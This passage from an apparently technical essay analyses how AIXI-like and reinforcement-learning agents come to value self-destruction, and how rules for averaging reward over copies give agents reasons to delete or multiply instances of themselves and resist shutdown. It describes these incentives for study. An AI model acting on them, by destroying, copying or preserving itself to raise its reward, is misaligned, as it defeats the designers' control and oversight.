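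The negative result assumes the worst possible sequence of actions. A working joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would behave well in reasonable environments. They also prove nothing about physical damage. An agent might predict its actions perfectly without knowing which object in the room computes them, or what would happen if an anvil fell on that object.

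They prefer an approach based on reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. If the candidate environments can also use the oracle, the agent is no harder to compute than they are, and its own actions can come from a process it considers possible. Self-AIXI, a related agent, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and plans only one step ahead. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct such an agent, and suggests that people are in a similar position, since we plan without knowing which strategy we will finally follow.

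*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends this work to agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself and how it learns. Its main application is cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent that plays against an exact copy of itself can treat its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice, and therefore cooperate.

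In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring described an agent that is only a collection of bits inside the environment's computation, so damaging those bits damages the agent. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

### What trained agents do

Reinforcement-learning agents sometimes end their own runs early. They usually train in simulated runs called episodes, which may stop when the agent enters a terminal state, such as a fall or a pit. The program then begins another episode, so ending one is only a rough analogue of destroying hardware. It still shows how agents respond to the value that a designer assigns to the end of an episode.

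Researchers noticed the effect years ago in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a test with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. Over ten steps, an agent that stays collects a total of 10 or −10, while one that exits immediately collects almost none of that. An algorithm biased towards early exits does well in the negative version and badly in the positive one, so its good score in the negative version alone could be mistaken for skill. *DERAIL* attributes such biases to the many implementations that wrongly give terminal states a value of zero.

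Some imitation learners use the logarithm of a score between 0 and 1 as their reward. This is never positive, so ending the episode, after which the agent gets zero reward, can be better than continuing. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains that such an agent tends to end the episode as soon as it can, even if that means abandoning the task. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to perform physical skills, also gave them zero reward for the rest of an episode after a fall, but this discourages falling when the character could otherwise have collected positive rewards.

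*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes an agent that collects achievements, loses and regains health, and can walk into lava. It ended 69.0 per cent of its evaluation episodes in the lava. The agent's reward falls by 0.1 when it loses a health point, while lava ends the episode without penalty. It gets the 0.1 back when it regains the point, but rewards count for 1 per cent less with each step of delay, so a point lost now and regained 50 steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about −0.04. In one episode the agent had collected almost every achievement by step 300, and little reward remained to offset such losses except a diamond, which it found at step 610.

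The paper suggests a penalty for ending the episode as the simplest remedy. This could work on an agent that values ending in the lava at zero and continuing at slightly below zero. It would not work on an agent that leaves episodes ending in lava out of its average, because the penalty would be left out with them.

The 69 per cent doesn't by itself prove that lava was the best choice under those rewards. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) shows how to check this in a small task with a goal eight steps away and a pit four steps away. The pit is the better destination if its reward is above 7.774. In one setting below that threshold, the best policy was worth 6.38 and going to the pit about 4.0, but the trained agent still went to the pit because it had kept ending episodes there before it could discover the goal. Comparing the agent's behaviour with the calculated optimum separates poor training from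 a badly chosen reward, which looking at the behaviour alone can't do.

None of these works reports survival-conditional reasoning in a trained agent. In their examples, outcomes that end the episode still count towards the expected reward, with a stated or implied value. A designer could still introduce the fault by accident. If robots stored their training records on board and the records of destroyed robots were lost, the remaining data would show the average reward only for robots that survived. An agent trained on that data would learn to prefer actions that destroy the robot when they fail, because those failures would be missing from the data.

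### Changes that tell the causes apart

The differences between these agents suggest some tests. In the table, the anvil agent expects its percepts to continue after an act that will destroy it, and the survival-conditional agent faces an act it has some chance of surviving.

| Change | Anvil agent | Survival-conditional agent | Agent fleeing negative rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell it truthfully that the act destroys its hardware | Stops | Carries on | Carries on |
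| Raise all rewards above zero | Carries on | Carries on | Stops |
| Make destruction independent of reward | Carries on | Loses its motive but remains indifferent | Carries on |

Learning the truth about the danger stops the agent with the dirty camera from smashing the housing, because the value it assigns to that act falls from about 100.9 to 0. The information must be in a form the agent can use. AIXI has no hypothesis about its own hardware, so its designers would have to convince it that no reward will follow the act. The truth would not stop the survival-conditional agent, which already knows about the danger but removes it from the calculation by dividing by the probability of survival.

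Raising every reward by the same amount removes the reason to escape negative rewards, but it doesn't change how the survival-conditional agent ranks its options. It doesn't change the anvil agent's ranking either, because that agent expects to collect the extra reward whatever it does.

Suppose we change the lottery device so that it destroys the hardware in 99 per cent of draws, whether the agent has won or lost. The survival-conditional value is then 0.109 with the device on or off, so the agent has no reason to prefer either, but a bonus of 0.001 would be enough to make it switch the device on. If the designer subtracts 2 from both prizes, an agent that uses the unconditional value expects −1.891 with the device off and about −0.019 with it on, so it too would switch the device on.

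One agent can have several of these faults. A normalised joint AIXI might learn exactly how its computer works and what the original lottery device does to it, but it would still switch the device on.

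## Which worlds contain the agent

A designer must decide which possible worlds to include before averaging reward over them. AIXI's format assumes the agent is present, but when a world is represented as a program, the designer must first find the agent in the history that the program produces.

A safe criterion would give the same list of worlds whatever the agent does. Otherwise the agent could raise its average by removing the worlds where it does badly from the list, as in quantum suicide.

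### Hardware, percepts and dependence

The simplest criterion is that a world contains the agent if it contains a particular piece of hardware, such as the computer in room 12. But if an operator moves the program to a new server and scraps the old computer, the world no longer contains the agent by this criterion, although the same procedure is still making the choices. A world with different physics may contain nothing that corresponds to the computer.

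Finding the computer also doesn't reveal what the agent observed. That requires a bridge rule, which translates the physical state of the world into the agent's observations and its actions into physical events. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), think that a bridge rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics, and that a rule for reading observations from a clump of dust is about as long as one for reading them from a computer. So an agent that reasons with such rules initially considers it as plausible that it is dust as that it is a robot.

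A designer could instead include a world if the agent's percepts so far occur somewhere in that world's history. This criterion still includes worlds where the agent has moved to the new server, but it also includes worlds that contain only a recording of the percepts and no agent. It also brings back quantum suicide, because the agent's percepts stop in a world where it destroyed itself, and that world cannot match a percept history that continues past that point. A designer who averages reward only over worlds that match up to some later step has therefore conditioned on survival.

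A world's history depends ambiently on the agent if it would have been different had the agent's decision procedure, wherever it runs, given different outputs. Ambient dependence is a criterion that doesn't start from the machine or its experiences.

### Explicit and ambient dependence

Newcomb's problem shows how this differs from the usual way of describing a choice. An agent may take one or both of two boxes. The first holds 1,000. A reliable predictor has put 1,000,000 in the second if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted the agent would take both.

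In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) writes Newcomb's problem as short programs. In one version, the world program takes the agent's action as an input and contains a separate predictor program, which always gives the same output as the agent but need not resemble it in any other way. If the agent considers only how the outcome depends on that input, it treats the predictor's output as fixed. Taking both boxes then adds 1,000 whatever that output is, so the agent takes both and gets 1,000.

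Nesov instead inserts the agent's own program where the input was, without marking where it was inserted. The world is now a constant program with no input, and the agent has to work out where its output affects the result. It can prove that the world-program returns 1,000,000 if it takes one box and 1,000 if it takes both, so it takes one box. This reasoning includes the effect of the agent's choice through the predictor, which the marked input left out.

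An agent can affect a program even though the program's output is already determined. The agent usually can't work out that output, or its own decision, in advance. But it can prove conditional statements about the consequences of each decision, and then make one of the conditions true by deciding.

The double counting that the commenter complained about in 2011 comes from AIXI's reliance on explicit dependence. If a world contains three instances of the agent, a theorist can mark any one of them as the place where the action enters. AIXI's mixture then contains three candidate environments for that one world, and in each, the behaviour of the other two instances is part of the surroundings.

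### Updateless decision theory

The commenter's proposed remedy was a version of AIXI based on updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai had described on LessWrong in 2009. A UDT agent chooses one policy, a complete plan for what to do after every possible series of observations. It takes the policy π for which this sum is largest:

Σ_w P(w) · U(H_w(π))

Here *w* ranges over the world-programs, and P(w) is the prior weight of each. H_w(π) is the history *w* would have if the agent's procedure carried out π, and U is the utility of that history. The agent never updates P(w) on what it observes.

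Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for 10. On heads, it pays the agent 100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. A policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45, so a UDT agent pays. An agent that updates after seeing tails gives the heads world no weight, so it refuses. The UDT agent still counts the heads world after seeing tails because it doesn't exclude worlds based on what it observes. For the same reason, it still counts worlds where it has stopped observing anything.

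Wei Dai's theory uses an unspecified "mathematical intuition module" to work out H_w(π). *Ambient decision theory*, a LessWrong wiki page, describes a variant that uses first-order logic instead.

UDT also replaces reward with a utility function over whole histories. The designer therefore has to assign a utility to every history, including those in which a computer is destroyed. A reinforcement learner has no such function, so someone has to determine its reward from the history.

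### The test proposed in 2011

The commenter's remark about counting only the world-programs that depend on the agent was terse, and what follows is one interpretation of it. Count world-program *w* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

H_w(π) ≠ H_w(π′)

Then read the agent's reward from the history of each counted world.

A world in which the agent destroyed itself passes this test, because a different policy would have left the hardware intact. The test covers all the policies, so whether a world passes doesn't depend on which one the agent follows. Rescaling the weights of the counted worlds would therefore divide the value of every policy by the same number and leave their order unchanged. By contrast, the survival-conditional value divides by the probability of survival, which changes with the policy.

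Take the lottery with the device that destroys the agent's hardware after a loss. Let there be 100 world-programs of equal weight, one with a winning draw worth 1 and 99 with losing draws worth 0.1. All 100 depend on whether the agent switches the device on, so all 100 count. With the device off, the average reward is 0.109. With it on, the average is

(1 + 99 × r) / 100

where *r* is the reward for a world in which the device destroyed the agent. The test doesn't supply *r*. If *r* is 0, the average is 0.01 and the agent leaves the device off. If *r* is above 0.1, the agent switches it on. If the designer leaves *r* blank and averages over the worlds where there is a reward to read, the result is 1, and quantum suicide has returned.

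A world-program that computes an evolving wave function contains all the draws in a single history. The program passes the test as a whole, but someone could still read rewards only from the branches where an instance survives. The test therefore prevents whole worlds from being dropped, but the original quantum case also needs a rule for reading rewards within one world.

### Five cases

The three criteria give different answers in the following worlds. The original hardware is absent from the first four.

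| World | Named hardware | Matching percepts | Ambient dependence | Reward to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy runs on another server | No | Yes | Yes | The copy's |
| A simulation runs on hardware of a different design | No | Yes, if the percepts match | Yes | The simulated agent's |
| Only a recording of a run exists | No | Yes | No | Numbers that no agent receives |
| A predictor works out the agent's choice | No | No | Yes | None |
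| The agent is destroyed midway | Until destruction | Until destruction | Yes | Only what came before |

The commenter had the copy and the simulation in mind, because the aim was to accept the agent on any hardware.

The recording, a world-program that contains a typed-in list of the agent's actions, is a harder case. The list would have stayed the same if the agent's procedure had given different outputs, so it doesn't depend on the procedure. But Nesov's predictor is also a fixed program with a fixed output. If someone ran it once and typed the result in its place, the world's history wouldn't change, yet the test would stop counting the world. So the test's result depends on the world's history and also on how the world-program produces that history, or on what someone can infer about the program.

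Suppose that in the fourth world a shopkeeper in a distant city works out whether the agent would haggle and sets prices accordingly. The agent never visits and receives nothing there. The shop's history depends on the agent's policy, so the test counts this world even though it doesn't contain the agent in any ordinary sense. This does little harm, because no policy earns a reward there. If the designer enters the same number for every policy, this world adds the same amount to the value of each.

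Worlds that fail the test also have the same history under every policy, so including them would not change the agent's choice. UDT assigns a utility to every history, so it can include these worlds and does not need the test. The test helps a reward-based agent that has no reward to read in some worlds.

The missing number matters when the agent earns rewards under some policies and not under others. Suppose an agent receives 3 at every step, and its policy destroys it after four of ten possible steps. If the designer enters 0 for each of the six missing steps, the destructive policy totals 12, but if the designer enters 3, it totals 30, the same as if the agent had survived. The history gives no reason to choose one value over the other.

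### Supposing a false output

The test requires someone to work out what a world would have been like if a fixed procedure had given a different output. But a computer program with no input has only one output. Supposing it had another is like supposing that 7 is even, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a false statement.

Nesov's approach depends on the agent not knowing which supposition is false. Suppose the agent could prove that it won't take both boxes. It could then prove that taking both pays 1,000 and also that it pays 10 million, so its comparison of the options would be worthless. The discussion under *Controlling Constant Programs* mentions a remedy, which is to make the agent take any action it has proved it won't take. An agent with consistent reasoning can then never find such a proof, because it would respond by taking the action, which would make the conclusion false.

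This protects the agent from one kind of bad proof, but it doesn't define what the world would have been like. The method also needs proofs about the whole world-program, which are infeasible for any world of realistic size, so an agent would have to reason about logical facts that it can neither prove nor refute. Nobody has a satisfactory general account of how one program's behaviour influences another's when neither contains the other's code. Without one, the dependence test is exact only in small examples like Nesov's.

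### Finding processes equivalent to oneself

Even with a good theory of such suppositions, an agent would need to recognise its own procedure in a history made of particles. Yudkowsky raised this problem in a discussion of one of Bensinger's posts about AIXI. Another commenter had argued that UDT makes special bridge rules unnecessary. We can predict from Fermat's Last Theorem that no computer searching for a counterexample will find one. An agent's decision is also a logical fact about what some procedure outputs, so it has consequences for every machine that runs the procedure. We may be unsure whether a given machine runs it, but we may be just as unsure whether a given machine is really searching for counterexamples to Fermat's Last Theorem, and any general intelligence has to handle that kind of uncertainty.

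Yudkowsky accepted that UDT might solve one part of the problem, but pointed out that it has no prior over universes and no exact way to identify processes "computationally isomorphic to yourself", meaning those that carry out the same computation as the agent. He also asked how the agent should connect a newly installed sensor to its existing policy, which maps fixed kinds of input to actions.

The commenter replied that reducing a problem to another one that researchers must solve anyway counts as solving it. Yudkowsky did not use "solving" that way, and Bensinger objected that merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier or teaches us something. The disagreement is partly about what "solving" means, but the gap that Yudkowsky identified is real, because no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same outputs.

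*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, a LessWrong post from March 2012, proposes a partial method. The agent's "Correlator" module takes the source code of two programs and searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, that their structures are similar enough for their outputs to match. This could find copies and close variants, but it could miss a predictor like Nesov's, which matches the agent's output but need not share its structure.

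Another participant described how a UDT agent would approach the anvil problem. The agent would search its models of the world for structures that depend on its output, and notice that dropping the anvil would destroy many of them. Unless it had very strange preferences, it would rate the action as bad. The agent's caution in this account comes from its preferences, since the search only identifies what it would lose.

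### Which computations a world runs

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) replaces the search for matching code with a mathematical definition. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy describes in the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) as a response to cases where the true environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses. An agent inside a universe always faces this problem, since it can't hold a complete description of something larger than itself. The agent's hypotheses are therefore sets of probability distributions, like the credal sets in Wyeth and Hutter's work, and it plans for the worst distribution in the set.

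A hypothesis in this theory describes both the physical state of the world and the outputs of all programs. An operation called the bridge transform adds a set of possible output assignments that the physical facts do not distinguish. If a program has the same output in every assignment in the set, the physical facts fix that output, and the world counts as running the program.

For a single program that outputs 0 or 1, the highest probability that the world does not run the program is 1 minus the total variation distance between the distributions that the hypothesis gives for the two outputs. This distance measures how far apart two distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the hypothesis links the program to a lamp, which is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if it is 0. The distance is 0.7, so the highest probability that the world does not run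 the program is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. This is the part of the lamp's behaviour that would be the same whatever the program's output.

The world would certainly run the program if the lamp always showed the output, but might not run it at all if the lamp ignored the output. The transform resembles the 2011 test, but it gives a degree, applies to each program separately, and doesn't require anyone to recognise code. One finds the agent by identifying the histories of observations for which the world runs the agent's own program. A hypothesis may imply no copies of the agent, one copy, or many.

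The definition needs uncertainty about what programs output. In a comment on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy explains that the universe always counts as running "2 + 2", because the result is already known. If hypotheses were single probability distributions, almost every program would always count as running. So which programs a world runs seems to depend partly on what the agent already knows. Kosoy and Appel discuss this and leave open whether the answer is objective.

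Kosoy and Appel also treat memory differently from UDT. A UDT agent chooses what its procedure does on every input, including the inputs of copies that someone has started with false memories. Kosoy and Appel argue that an agent can't learn anything unless it trusts its memory. Their agent is responsible for its action after a given history only if the world also ran its program at each earlier step of that history. They call this definition tentative.

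### Monotonicity and the agent's own end

The bridge transform can show that a world runs a program but never that it doesn't, because a closer look at the physics might reveal more computations. Kosoy and Appel conclude that an agent's loss, the quantity it tries to minimise, must never rise when the world runs more computations. They call this the monotonicity principle.

In Kosoy's example, an agent can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. A world where it has neither experience must be no better than a world where it has just one, which must be no better than a world where it has both. An agent that would rather see nothing than see the green room breaks this rule.

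For a selfish agent, which cares only about its own experiences, no outcome can therefore be worse than death. Kosoy and Appel propose a loss function with this property. For each history that some copy of the agent experiences, they calculate the loss under the worst possible continuation from the point where that history stops. The agent's loss is the lowest of these values. Suppose an agent with only one copy will have a total loss of 2 if it lives to the end of its run, and of 9 under the worst continuation from now. If it dies now, its loss is 9.

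This supplies the number missing from the dependence test. Wyeth and Hutter's Choquet integral also uses the worst continuation for the missing value, though it interprets lost probability differently. Under both rules, an agent that expects only bad rewards can't do better by destroying itself.

The protection is weaker when a world contains several copies. If one copy wins a lottery and another loses, the winner alone determines the loss, so destroying the loser doesn't change it. The agent would accept the destruction in exchange for a small bonus to the winner. The monotonicity principle doesn't require this result, since a loss function that added up contributions from every copy could also satisfy it. Kosoy and Appel describe their definition as somewhat arbitrary.

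The theory also implies that if the shopkeeper predicts a selfish agent by simulating it in detail, the agent should expect to experience the simulation, and the agent's loss can depend on what happens there. Kosoy and Appel treat this as an artefact that an agent with wider concerns should be able to avoid.

Kosoy and Appel find the monotonicity principle odd. It implies that the destruction of everything is the worst possible outcome and that adding a separate world can never make things worse, but people can imagine worlds they would call worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel consider several responses. Perhaps only perfect physicalists have to obey the principle, and humans aren't perfect physicalists. Perhaps the formalism is wrong. Perhaps an agent that seems to prefer death doubts that death is the end, since it has never died. Or perhaps we should accept the consequences. They also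 note that the principle makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down. About a year later, Kosoy still regarded the conflict with human preferences as the strongest objection to the theory.

Later work has addressed two of the gaps. The original theory described a world by a set of ordinary physical states, which doesn't fit quantum mechanics. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* outlines an interpretation based on which computations a quantum world runs. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives new definitions that remove the monotonicity requirement, which it calls the biggest limitation of the earlier version. Without that requirement, an agent can prefer its own destruction to some of the lives it might have, and its designer must again decide how bad that destruction is.

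## Adding up reward over instances and worlds

Suppose a designer can find every instance of the agent in every possible world and read the reward each one receives. The designer still has to combine those rewards into one number per policy before the agent can compare policies. Some ways of combining them give the agent a reason to delete instances of itself, and others give it a reason to make more.

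### Four totals

Let P(w) be the prior weight of world *w*, n_w the number of instances in it, and R_w the sum of their rewards. Σ adds over all worlds, and Σ′ adds over only the worlds that contain at least one instance. The designer could use any of these totals:

- Sum over instances: Σ P(w) · R_w
- Pooled average: [Σ P(w) · R_w] / [Σ P(w) · n_w]
- Within-world average, leaving out empty worlds: [Σ′ P(w) · R_w / n_w] / [Σ′ P(w)]
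- Within-world average, scoring empty worlds zero: Σ′ P(w) · R_w / n_w

If each world contains at most one instance, the sum and the average that scores empty worlds as zero both reduce to the unconditional value. The other two reduce to the survival-conditional value.

Suppose a fair coin determines how many instances of the agent run. If it lands heads, one instance runs and receives a reward of 1. If it lands tails, nine instances run and receive 0 each. The agent can adopt a policy that deletes some or all of the tails instances before their rewards arrive, and a deleted instance no longer counts towards n_w.

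| Rule | Nine tails instances | One left | None left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pooled average | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Within-world average, empty worlds left out | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Within-world average, empty worlds zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The deletions don't increase any instance's reward. The pooled average rises because the expected total reward stays at 0.5 while the expected number of instances falls from 5 to 1 after the first eight deletions, and to 0.5 after the ninth. The within-world average that leaves out empty worlds stays the same through the first eight deletions, since the tails world averages 0 whether it has nine instances or one. The ninth deletion empties the tails world, so this average then includes only the heads world.

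Lowering every reward by 1 makes deletion pay under all four rules:

| Rule | Nine tails instances | One left | None left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −4.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Pooled average | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Within-world average, empty worlds left out | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Within-world average, empty worlds zero | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The sum implicitly assigns 0 to an instance that doesn't exist, just as standard AIXI assigns 0 to death, so it depends on where the designer sets the zero of the reward scale. When rewards are positive, copying an agent increases the sum. If each instance received 2 on heads and 1 on tails, a tenth tails instance would add 0.5 to the sum.

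An agent that uses the pooled average gains by deleting any instance that earns less than the average and copying any that earns more. With the original rewards, making 80 copies of the heads instance would raise the pooled average from 0.1 to 0.9, even though the coin would still land heads only half the time. The within-world averages create the same incentives inside each world. If one tails instance received 1 and the other eight received 0, deleting those eight would raise the tails average from 1/9 to 1. Leaving empty worlds out of the calculation also gives the agent a reason to empty any world that does worse than the rest, whereas scoring them zero gives it a reason to empty only worlds with a negative average.

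### What an instance should believe

Two of these rules correspond to positions in a debate about self-locating belief, or what someone should believe when several people may be in exactly their situation. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. An experimenter puts Beauty to sleep on Sunday and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes on Monday only. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. When she wakes, how probable should she think heads is?

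*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) sets out the two usual answers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), Beauty keeps the ordinary probability of each world and treats herself as a random pick from the observers in it, so heads has probability 1/2. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she treats herself as a random pick from all possible observers, so the three possible awakenings are equally likely and heads has probability 1/3. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (Barlow, 2025) describes the main approaches on a single probability space that obeys the standard axioms, so they can be compared precisely.

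In the coin example, an instance that follows SIA gives heads a probability of 0.1, because one of the ten equally weighted instances is in the heads world. Its expected reward is 0.1, the same as the pooled average. An instance that follows SSA gives heads a probability of 0.5 and expects a reward of 0.5, the same as the within-world average without empty worlds.

Neither belief is enough to motivate deletion. If an instance fixes its probabilities before comparing actions, deleting the tails instances gains nothing, since they receive 0 whether or not they are deleted. The agent gains an incentive to delete them when it recalculates the probabilities for each policy, using only the instances that the policy would leave. It then treats its own deletions as evidence that the coin will land heads.

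### Belief or concern for copies

Armstrong doubts that the debate about probabilities needs an answer before an agent can act. He offers Beauty a coupon, each time she wakes, that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose she pays £x. On Sunday she knows that her awakenings will all reach the same decision. If she adds up the results of every awakening, the expected gain is

½ · (−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

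so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she averages over the awakenings in each world, it is

½ · (−x) + ½ · (1 − x) = ½ − x

and she should buy only below £1/2. These are the prices one would expect from a believer in SIA and a believer in SSA, but the coin has a probability of one half in both calculations. The difference comes from how Beauty counts her copies.

The pooled average is the sum divided by the expected number of instances, so the two rules rank all policies alike as long as no policy changes that number. Bets do not change it, so both rules lead to the same bets. An engineer who tested an agent only on bets could not tell which rule it followed, but the pooled average would make the agent delete its unsuccessful instances.

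Armstrong's anthropic decision theory generalises this method. It uses the ordinary probabilities of worlds and accounts for links between agents' decisions. He describes it as the anthropic version of updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent chooses one policy in advance. He also finds that selfishness is harder to define than altruism, which matters for an agent built to maximise its own reward. In one example, either Beauty or her double, Snow White, exists after heads, with equal chances, and both exist after tails. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she gives zero value to the world where only Snow White exists, and pays up to £2/3. If she cares about whichever of them exists after heads, she pays only up to £1/2. The price that an agent told to maximise "my reward" would pay therefore depends on whether a lone copy counts as "me".

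Oddly, averaging also makes Beauty's bets depend on bystanders whom the coin doesn't affect. If she includes one bystander in the average, the highest price she will pay rises from £1/2 to £4/7, and with more bystanders it approaches £2/3. Armstrong compares this to a known problem with SSA, whose probabilities depend on which group of observers someone includes in the sample. If a designer averaged reward within worlds, they could change an agent's bets by starting idle copies of it.

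The size of a population can also distort an agent's choices between outcomes. In another of Armstrong's examples, an event X ensures humanity's survival, and an unrelated event Y has the same probability. The agent chooses between a coupon that pays £1 if X happens and one that pays £1 if Y happens. Suppose each event has a probability of one half, and the population is 1,000 if X happens and 10 otherwise. For an agent that averages over everyone, the X coupon is worth 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005. The Y coupon is worth 0.5 × (0.5/1,000 + 0.5/10), or about 0.025, which is about 50 times as much. Armstrong points out that preferring the Y coupon looks like fear of extinction, but the preference arises because a pound raises the average more when fewer people exist.

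Other writers think self-locating probabilities still matter. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that SIA and some forms of SSA can be justified as theories of belief, and that awkward results from combining them with a decision theory don't refute them. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether different self-locating beliefs could lead an agent using causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, to choose the policy that was best in advance. Part of its analysis covers beliefs about an agent's future actions as well as its present situation. Both concern what an instance should believe, whereas the incentives in the coin example come from dividing by a number the agent controls.

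### Weighing instances by their description

The four rules give every instance in a world equal weight, whereas a proposal called UDASSA gives more weight to instances that are easier to describe. The wiki page *UDASSA* credits Wei Dai with the original idea, which he posted to a mailing list, and suggests that Paul Christiano reinvented it in 2011. By then Dai had abandoned it for UDT.

The "universal distribution" in UDASSA gives each pattern of information a measure that halves with every extra bit in its shortest program, like the weights of AIXI's environments. The "absolute self-selection assumption" is that someone should regard their present moment of experience as a random pick from all such moments, weighted by that measure. Hal Finney's *UD + ASSA* (2005) presented the distribution as a theory of what exists and the assumption as a theory of what to expect. According to LessWrong's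 *UDASSA* page, one attraction of this weighting is that its likelihood ratio to any other sampling assumption has a bound that depends only on the other assumption's complexity.

Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* suggests that most of an observer's measure comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that picks out the observer in it. If these parts take *k* and *c* bits, the observer gets a weight of about 2^(−k−c). In the coin example, picking out one of nine equally accessible tails instances takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2, more bits than picking out the only heads instance. Each tails instance then has a ninth of the heads instance's weight, so the nine together have the same weight as the heads instance, and the expected reward is 0.5.

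Instances rarely take the same number of bits to describe. If one takes 10 fewer bits than another, it gets 1,024 times the weight, and its reward almost entirely determines the value of the world they share. An agent that ranked policies this way could have a reason to put its highest-reward instance beside a conspicuous landmark, where it would be easier to describe.

Finney held that exact copies increase an observer's measure. A commenter on Wei Dai's *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* doubted that they always do, because copying may only split the existing measure among the copies. Both can be right in different cases, depending on how many extra bits it takes to find one copy among the others.

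Wei Dai's own objection, from 2007, is that an observer's measure is the wrong quantity for making decisions. Imagine that a scientist has uploaded you into a computer and rolls a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you. He then asks whether it landed on 0, and he will support your family if you answer correctly. All the copies give the same answer. Counting copies gives a probability of 91/(91 + 9) = 0.91 that the die landed on 0. But Dai would answer "no", because he cares about whether the family is supported, and that answer gets them support in nine outcomes out of ten, however many copies give it.

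Another commenter replied that the universal distribution would give 0 a probability of only 0.1, because specifying one copy takes extra bits. That removes the conflict in this example, but only because the extra bits cancel the extra copies. A more general answer in the same discussion is that the family receives its support once per universe rather than once per copy. A probability of 0.91 could then be correct as an expectation but wrong to use for this bet.

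### Whether AIXI favours worlds with many copies

The 2011 complaint was that AIXI counts a world once for each instance of the agent in it. In its example, a coin toss leads either to one agent or to very many identical ones, and AIXI hardly considers what its actions do in the world with one agent.

With nine instances, AIXI would give tails nine times the weight of heads. Suppose it can take a bet in which an instance gains 5 on heads and loses 1 on tails. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the bet is worth −0.4, so AIXI refuses. With equal weights it is worth 2, so AIXI accepts.

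The complaint is correct about the number of candidate environments, but their total weight is another matter. A candidate's program has to generate the world and also find the instance whose percepts it outputs. For a world that takes *k* bits and instances that take c₁, c₂ and so on to find, the total is

2^(−k−c₁) + 2^(−k−c₂) + …

If locating an instance takes the same number of bits however many there are, nine instances get nine times the weight of one. If the extra bits needed to tell them apart exactly offset their number, the total weight doesn't change. So whether AIXI double-counts depends on whether Solomonoff induction gives more weight to worlds with more copies, and LessWrong users disagree about that.

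*The Presumptuous Philosopher, self-locating information, and Solomonoff induction* begins with a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom. Two physical theories are equally simple, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells physicists not to bother with an experiment to decide between them, because the larger universe is a trillion times as likely. The post argues that it takes more bits to name person number 10 billion than person number 1. If person number N has a weight of 1/N, the total for *n* people is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows only as fast as the logarithm of *n*. A universe with a trillion people then has about 28 times the weight of a universe with one.

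The post also notes that this calculation, strangely, gives a factor of only about 2 when there are a trillion copies in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger, although the ratio of populations hasn't changed.

Several commenters thought that even this advantage was too large. A program must be able to tell where a number ends, and the extra bits this requires make the series converge to a constant however many people there are. Another commenter gave every person in a universe of a trillion copies a number of the same length, about 40 bits, so that each person's weight falls by the same factor as the population grows. This commenter objected to making person 1 more likely than person 10 billion, because the order of the numbers is arbitrary. A third approach identifies each observer by position in space instead of by number. Three more bits cover eight times the volume,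 so the density of copies matters rather than their total number.

*Solomonoff induction and Sleeping Beauty* argues for the opposite conclusion, that Solomonoff induction agrees with SIA. In Armstrong's version of the problem, "heads" is enough to identify the Monday awakening after heads, and "Tuesday" is enough to identify the Tuesday awakening after tails. Identifying the Monday awakening after tails requires both the day and the coin result, which takes one more bit. But these can come in either order, and the two resulting descriptions together have as much weight as one of the shorter descriptions, so each awakening has a probability of 1/3.

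This count leaves out the longer descriptions of the first two awakenings, such as "tails, and it is Tuesday". If we include them, the probabilities become 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4, so heads gets 3/8, which is between the two standard answers. The post concedes that there is no proof for the general case. None of these arguments identifies the shortest programs that would find a machine in a realistic world, and those programs also depend on the choice of universal machine.

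### Copies that are later deleted

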